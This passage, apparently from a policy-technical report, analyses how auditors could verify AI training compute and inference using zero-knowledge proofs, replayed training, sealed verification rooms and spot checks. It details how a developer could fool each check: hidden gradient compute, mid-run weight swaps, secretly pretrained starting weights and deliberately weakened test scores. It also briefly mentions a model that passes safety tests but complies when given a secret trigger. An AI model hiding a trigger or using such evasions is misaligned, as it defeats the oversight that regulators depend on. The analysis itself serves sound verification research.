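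To hide compute, the developer would have to put extra examples into the declared steps. The committed inputs would all be genuine, so opening them would not reveal the extra examples, which would show up only in the weight gradients. If the developer commits to a separate gradient for each of the 7,800 slices of a batch, it could add the gradient from millions of hidden tokens to one slice per batch. The auditor would then have to test about 36,000 random slices to have a 99% chance of finding a false one.

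Such a test could take little compute, because the hidden tokens would change nearly every number in the gradient. Recomputing one number takes about 184,000 constraints, or a fraction of a second on one GPU, plus the work of opening the inputs. The test can therefore probably close the gap for very little money, but the proposed checks don't include it.

#### More steps

After each step, the machines in a cluster exchange gradients or weights. The anchor can count these exchanges, and the auditor can compare the count with the number of steps in the developer's record. Detecting a discrepancy such as 975,000 versus 257,000 requires no cryptographic proof.

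This check relies entirely on the anchor, so it fails if the extra steps ran where the anchor records nothing, either on another cluster or inside a single server. A server with eight GPUs is far too small for the Llama run, but it could be enough for some fine-tuning.

### What the low estimate covers

Most of the estimated $15,000 to $25,000 is for one full-step proof at initialisation, which costs about $14,000. The rest covers around ten checks of the training data, enough to detect a doubling of the data 99.9% of the time. Comparing the number of steps costs almost nothing. A general audit would cost $7 million to $14 million because it requires 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs, so the threshold audit would be 280 to 930 times cheaper.

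Elsewhere in their paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proof at initialisation would cost only $1,000 if the auditor chose a smaller batch. That looks too low, because each matrix needs 4,605 checks regardless of batch size, and most of them involve sums over the model's width, which stays the same.

The figures for both audits exclude the anchor and the slowdown from deterministic training. A threshold audit might avoid most of the slowdown, because the auditor can count exchanges and open training data without a replay. But without determinism, the auditor could never check an update later in the run.

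Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the larger audit as the default rather than relying fully on the lower figure, partly because a formal analysis could still reveal cases that the four checks miss.

### Cases outside the list

At least two such cases already exist, and both involve weights whose history isn't in the record.

As in the first section, a developer could secretly train a model and commit to the result as its starting weights. If the secret training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the declared run took 0.8 × 10²⁵, the running total would include only the declared run and end below the EU threshold, even though the developer had accurately declared the model's shape, the data and the number of steps.

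The proof at initialisation doesn't prevent this, because it shows that the first step follows correctly from the committed weights, but not where those weights came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the weights' origin to a later version of the protocol.

The solution seems fairly simple in principle. The developer would generate the starting weights by applying a fixed rule to a public random number, and the auditor would open a few of them at random and recompute them. Training changes almost every weight, so checking even a handful would reveal whether the developer had started from an ordinary trained model. The rule would have to specify every detail, including how the weights are rounded and stored, because the comparison has to be exact.

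The other is the swap in the middle of the run, which takes only one false update. It makes the running total meaningless, because any amount of compute could have produced the new weights. The general audit of 1,000 steps has only a 0.1% chance of catching it. The $25,000 audit doesn't check any updates after the first step, so it would miss the swap unless the anchor recorded the new weights arriving.

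If the auditor also opened random weights after every step, the number of false steps needed for a swap would depend on how far a weight can move in one step. If the weights are typically around 0.01 in size and the optimiser moves each by at most about 0.0001 per step, the swap would take roughly 100 false steps. In a run of a million steps, an audit that fully checks 1,000 would then have about a 10% chance of finding a false step. That chance is a hundred times higher than before, but the audit again costs $14 million.

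With a 0.1% chance of detection, a fine of 3% of turnover has an expected value of 0.003% of turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600,000, probably less than it would save by avoiding the duties. The Commission's power to restrict access to the model is a stronger deterrent, since losing the EU market could cost far more than the fine.

### "At least" and "at most"

A proof can show that a computation took place, but not that no other computation did, so some claims about compute are much easier to prove than others.

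The easiest claim to prove is that the developer used *at least* a certain amount of compute. If the developer proves a million valid training steps, the auditor knows that somebody carried out roughly that much arithmetic. No law with an upper threshold requires this proof, because developers who want to avoid regulation have no reason to overstate their compute.

The AI Act needs a different claim, that *this model* took *at most* a certain amount of compute. A full proof of training can support it. If the proof covers every step from weights generated by a public rule to the final weights, the auditor knows that those steps are enough to produce the model. Other models the developer trained on hardware unknown to the auditor don't change this model's total, unless they produced some of its training data.

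The proof must also apply to the model that people use. Otherwise the developer could prove that it trained a small model, then sell access to a large one. An inference proof could prevent this if it used the same commitment to the weights as the last training step.

A sampled proof can't firmly cap the compute used to train the model, because a single unproved step can hide a swap of the weights. The auditor has to rely on evidence about the hardware, or the developer has to pay for a full proof, which would cost around $10 billion for the Llama run even in integer arithmetic. Restricting the claim to compute therefore saves a lot if the auditor already trusts the links between the steps, but very little if the auditor wants certainty.

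The third claim is that the developer used at most a certain amount of compute *on this hardware*, across all models. A treaty that limits total training would need this. One way to establish it is for the auditor to calculate how much work the chips could have done and subtract the work the developer has proved. The remainder is an upper limit on hidden work.

The remainder can be large. At peak speed, the 16,384 H100s of the Llama run could have done 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 68 days. The run used 3.8 × 10²⁵, which leaves 5.7 × 10²⁵, more than five times the EU threshold. At a more realistic 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would remain. Even a perfect proof of the entire run would therefore not rule out a second model above the threshold on the same chips. To get a tighter limit, the auditor would have to measure how busy the chips were.

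#### Evidence from outside the proof

Subtraction also requires a complete list of the chips. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 would take 29 days. The list would therefore have to include clusters of about a thousand chips. For a threshold of 10²⁶, it could leave out clusters of fewer than several thousand chips, unless they ran for years.

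The revoked US order also required companies to report clusters, but only those with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that size could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in a month.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators map large clusters using public reports and mandatory disclosures, including chip vendors' reports of large sales. Satellite images and data on energy use could reveal undeclared sites. Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The EU would find all of this hard to do alone, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

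The network anchor can tie the proved work to the listed chips only if inspectors confirm that it covers every cable and that the cluster has no other connections. Inspectors would also have to check that the listed chips are where the developer says they are. Even a better proof system would not remove the need for these inspections.

### What belongs in the total

Even with complete evidence, the auditor needs a rule for which operations to count, and the sources disagree. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the EU's definition covers all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data. They would count only operations that update the final model's weights or produce training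 signals that depend on that model's current state.

Generating synthetic training data can take far more compute than the training itself. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens generated by a model with 405 billion. Training takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Generating the text takes 2 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer kept only the best 1% of the generated text, generating all of it took 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times the threshold and almost 1,700 times the training compute.

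A proof can't establish how much generated text a developer discarded. That text isn't in the committed dataset and didn't affect the weights, so the developer could leave it out of the record. The narrower definition, which counts only training compute, suits a cryptographic proof much better because everything it counts leaves a trace in the training steps. But it lets a developer shift compute from training to generating data and produce a more capable model while staying below the threshold.

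In *distillation*, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, often from the probabilities the larger model assigns to each possible next token. Erben and colleagues count distillation when the larger model's outputs directly guide the training. With the same two models, each training token would also need a forward pass through the large model, which raises the compute per token about eighteenfold. The running total could include these passes if the training specification listed them. It is less clear whether to add the compute used to train the large model, and the study lists distillation among the open problems of measurement.

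#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning belongs in the total under both definitions, because the model's own answers determine what it learns from next. Its share of compute is no longer minor. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 went to training after the main run.

Total compute is harder to calculate than in ordinary training because the length of the answers isn't known in advance, so the developer would have to commit to the number of tokens generated at each step. Developers also often generate several answers to a question and train on only some of them. The developer can prove the total if the unused answers don't count toward it, as the narrower definition implies. If they do count, the auditor again has to rely on the developer to report work that left no trace.

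Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let a developer declare in advance that a run contains no reinforcement learning. This declaration would make the total compute simple to calculate, but it covers only the recorded run. The developer could later apply reinforcement learning to the finished weights, and the auditor would notice only by comparing the deployed model's commitment with the last commitment in the record.

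#### Fine-tuning by someone else

The compute total should carry over when another company fine-tunes a model. The second company would start its record from the first company's last commitment and its running total from the first company's final figure. This works only if the first company produced a proof. Most published models have none, so a company that builds on one can prove only the compute it added and has to rely on the original developer's estimate for the rest.

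Lawmakers also have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The vetoed California bill would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues raise the possibility that some developers will stop having separate runs and update one model continuously. The model's total compute would then eventually pass any fixed limit, however small each update was.

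## What cheaper checks exist, and what do they leave out?

Repeating a whole training run would cost an auditor about as much as the original run, or roughly a hundredth as much as a full proof in integer arithmetic. Testing the finished model or spot-checking its answers costs far less still. But an auditor who repeats the run sees the weights and the data, and the other two checks don't show how the developer trained the model.

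| Check | Rough cost | What it establishes | Who sees the weights | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof of training | $10 billion for Llama 3.1 405B | every step went as declared | only the developer | the proof software |
| Zero-knowledge test of the finished model | about $130 for Llama 3.1 405B and a million tokens of test text | the model's score on that text | only the developer | the proof software |
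| Repeating the whole run | $100 million or more for Llama 3.1 405B | every step went as declared | the developer and the auditor | its own hardware |
| Spot checks of inference | milliseconds per answer for a model with 7 billion parameters | the provider probably ran the committed model | the auditor sees some of them | that forgeries are hard to make |

Anyone else who relies on a repeated run also has to trust the auditor.

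### Testing the finished model

In *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, the auditor first announces what it will measure and which scores it will accept. The developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test text only after this commitment, and the developer proves the committed model's score on it. If the developer knew the text before committing, it could train the model on that text and get a good score that gives little information about the model's other abilities.

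The usual score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. To check fairness, the auditor can compare the loss on text about two groups of people. The auditor can also look for an unusually low loss on one document, which suggests the model has memorised it. A safety test could measure how likely the model is to refuse harmful requests.

For 512 tokens of test text on one A100, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once per model.

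Nobody has timed a complete proof. *zkLLMPoT* timed the main operations separately, on matrices of the right size filled with made-up numbers, and added up the times. In its comparison across model sizes, which includes the 13-billion-parameter model, it estimated some times from measurements at other sizes. A complete proof could take longer than these totals.

But faster provers already exist. The 131 seconds work out to about 20 picoseconds per parameter per token, while FlashProve takes 0.56. The test is essentially a proof of inference, so FlashProve's techniques should work for it. At FlashProve's speed, testing Llama 3.1 405B on a million tokens would take about 63 GPU-hours, or $130 at $2 per GPU-hour.

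The proof covers only a forward pass over the test text, so longer training doesn't increase the computation needed to produce it, but an auditor can't use it to check what data or compute the developer used. The score isn't a reliable guide to training compute either. A lower loss usually takes more training, but a developer who wants to stay below a compute threshold has a reason to make its model look weak. It can easily do so by fine-tuning the model to fail on certain kinds of text, and the proof of the bad score would still be valid. The test is more useful when a good score is hard to fake, as with general language ability. It is less reliable for safety, because a model could refuse every harmful request in the test and still comply when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase.

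### Repeating the training

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes that an auditor train the model again. The method is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the developer's result unless an auditor objects.

The developer hashes the weights at regular checkpoints during training and puts the hashes into a Merkle tree. The auditor gets the data, the settings and the random choices, repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the two roots match, all the checkpoints match too.

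If the roots differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint that doesn't match. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. Suppose there are eight checkpoints and the developer cheated between the fifth and the sixth. The hashes covering checkpoints 1 to 4 match, so the first difference must be in the second half. The hashes covering 5 and 6 differ, and comparing those two checkpoints individually shows that 5 matches and 6 doesn't. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning only the training between them, which also protects the developer from an auditor who lies.

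An auditor who repeats the entire run is certain to catch a single false step, such as a mid-run swap of the weights, while random sampling can miss it. From that step on, the auditor's weights no longer match the trainer's, even if the trainer computed every later step correctly.

#### Getting the same numbers on different GPUs

The comparison works only if honestly repeating the training gives exactly the same weights, but different types of GPU round differently. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties compute with more digits than they need and round after each operation. This removes most but not all of the differences. For example, if one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

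The developer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a result was close to such a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice. The auditor copies only these choices because copying every one would cause new errors. For example, if the developer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who gets 1.9999 and also rounds down gets 1.

In tests with three types of GPU and models of up to 117 million parameters, the auditor reproduced the weights exactly, correcting only about 20 to 25 numbers per step. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

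A dishonest developer could try different rounding choices and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the developer little power, because each of these models still comes from the declared data and settings. The models also differ less from one another than models trained on the same data in a different order. The researchers have not ruled out cleverer ways to exploit these choices.

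Repeating the training takes far less time than proving it. For an image network with about 10 million parameters, training and auditing take 6 seconds per step, compared with 22 minutes for Kaizen's proof. For logistic regression, they take 7 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for a proof. The actual gap for logistic regression is probably larger, because the 72 seconds exclude the proof's preparatory phase and apparently also the lengthy checks on the data.

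#### Who could repeat a frontier run?

An auditor repeating the Llama run at its original speed would need 16,384 H100s for more than two months. Few organisations other than governments and rival AI companies have that many. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that competing companies could audit each other. That may work for a client's small model, but it is hard to imagine a company letting a rival audit its most valuable one.

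Many auditors can share the work if the developer gives up all secrecy. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained using software that performs every operation in the same order on every supported chip. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer and get the same bits, without any rounding records. The developers published all the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and they want volunteers to certify individual steps until the whole run is covered. Until then, any step that nobody has replayed could be false.

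*Verde* (2025) instead has several companies carry out the same training, and a referee settles any disagreement. The client gets a correct result as long as at least one company is honest, but pays for the training at least twice. The companies also have to be independent. If they all rent the same data centre, one fault or attacker could affect them all.

An auditor can save money by replaying only some of the training steps, but may miss a false step unless they can guess where to look. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests a way to choose these steps for fine-tuning. The provider reports the loss and the size of the weight update at each step, and the auditor concentrates on steps with unusual values.

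Compared with purely random sampling, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the provider used a wrong learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the provider skipped updates. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate fell in the group of unusual steps, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates did. Xia and colleagues also used their knowledge of the false steps to decide how many steps to replay, which a real auditor couldn't do. And since the provider supplies the figures, it can report ordinary values for a step it wants to hide.

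### Repeating the computation in a sealed room

Rival governments would not give each other their models to retrain. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI), proposes a way to repeat selected computations without revealing them. The method is designed for an agreement between countries such as the US and China.

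The auditing takes place in an isolated facility inside the developer's data centre. At least three computers from separate supply chains repeat each selected computation. The developer, the auditor and a third party each trust a different one. The computers compare results, and only a very short message leaves the facility, such as the hashes of suspicious data. A glass splitter copies the outgoing light signal so that the developer and the auditor both see exactly what leaves. The splitter contains no electronics, so inspectors can check it with a microscope.

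Modern GPUs are too complex for either side to be sure that nobody has tampered with them. Each side therefore uses a small, simple processor to manage its GPU. The processor gives the GPU the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, then compares that result with the GPU's output. A sabotaged GPU could return a wrong answer, but it would lack the information needed to pick one that hides the cheating.

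The paper favours this plan over zero-knowledge proofs mainly because the proofs are not ready. The goal is a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Proofs still have a high overhead, and reproducing a GPU's exact order of rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. An isolated computer can run ordinary software, including an AI inspector that judges what a model was used for, a judgement that would be very hard to write as equations.

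For inference, the overhead may be easier to overcome than the mismatch in rounding. The paper's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. If 100 of those GPUs made proofs at zkLLM's speed, they would produce about 11,000 a day. If all the proofs passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. That limit still allows almost five million forbidden requests a day, but replaying the same sample would have the same limit.

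The sealed room also has weaknesses. The auditor's computer could leak one bit of secret information by deliberately giving a wrong result, which would stop the message from leaving. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Guards would have to watch the room and its cables for as long as the agreement lasts. Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet.

### Spot checks of a model's answers

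*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the added computation to almost nothing by checking only a tiny part of the computation behind each answer. The provider commits to the weights and to every value the network computed. The auditor then follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks one value in each layer.

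In the small network from the first section, the path starts at the output, 14. The provider opens the hidden values, 7 and 0, and the output weights, 2 and 5, and the auditor confirms that 2 × 7 + 5 × 0 = 14. The auditor then picks one of the two hidden units at random. If it picks the first, the provider opens the inputs, 3 and 1, and the weights, 2 and 1, and the auditor confirms that 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

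For Llama-2-7B, the provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values for 64 tokens, and opening them takes very little extra time. On the same consumer GPU, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a forward pass. The auditor's check takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

The guarantee is much weaker. A provider that wants to claim an output of 15 can change the second hidden value from 0 to 0.2, so that 2 × 7 + 5 × 0.2 = 15 and the first check passes. The auditor notices only if the path goes through the second hidden unit, which happens half the time. In a layer with 4,096 values, as in Llama-2-7B, a single path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching such a change. To catch it 99% of the time, the auditor would need about 19,000 paths, which would reveal nearly all the weights in layers of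 that width.

The method works better against a provider that runs a cheaper model and commits to that model's real values. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat-trained version and found clear differences on every path they tested. They also tried to forge the values by gradient descent, but the forgery was detectable on all 3.5 million paths they checked. These results show that some obvious attacks fail, but a better attack may exist. A guarantee against every kind of cheating remains an open problem for language models.

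Even a weak check can deter a company that swaps models routinely, because it faces a new check with each audited answer. But each check reveals some of the model's weights, so repeated audits would gradually expose a secret model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving each path in zero knowledge, which should still be much faster than proving the whole network, but they haven't built this yet.

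*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the user encrypts the prompt and hides a few test tokens in it, whose correct outputs are already known. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, so it has to run the right model on nearly all the tokens. In the paper's experiments, even a single step of fine-tuning changed the outputs at least 40 times as much as ordinary rounding differences did. One version of the method is about 15 times faster than zkLLM, but it assumes that the weights are public, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep them secret.

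### Why pay more for a zero-knowledge proof?

Adding auditors to re-execution makes cheating harder but leaks more likely. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, one honest auditor among many is enough to catch a false run, but if any auditor is dishonest or hacked, the developer's weights and data can leak. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this trade-off because the developer can give the same proof to a regulator, a rival government and the public, and each can check it without learning the weights or trusting the others.

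Confidential Computing can also keep the data secret, and it takes far less computing than a proof. The chip signs a statement about the program it ran, so everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all the guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Governments could also force their own manufacturers to help them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This change is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

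A sabotaged chip could leak the developer's secrets while generating a zero-knowledge proof, but it couldn't make a false statement pass, because the auditor checks the proof on its own computer. To show that a cluster ran nothing besides the proven computation, the auditor still needs trusted devices such as the network anchor.

For the Llama run, hiding the weights and data from the auditor would cost about $9.9 billion more than letting the auditor repeat the training. No developer would pay that, but the difference is small for fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a 13-billion-parameter model on patient records may not be allowed to show those records to an auditor. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 steps of this fine-tuning would take 90 to 220 GPU-hours and cost about $180 to $450.
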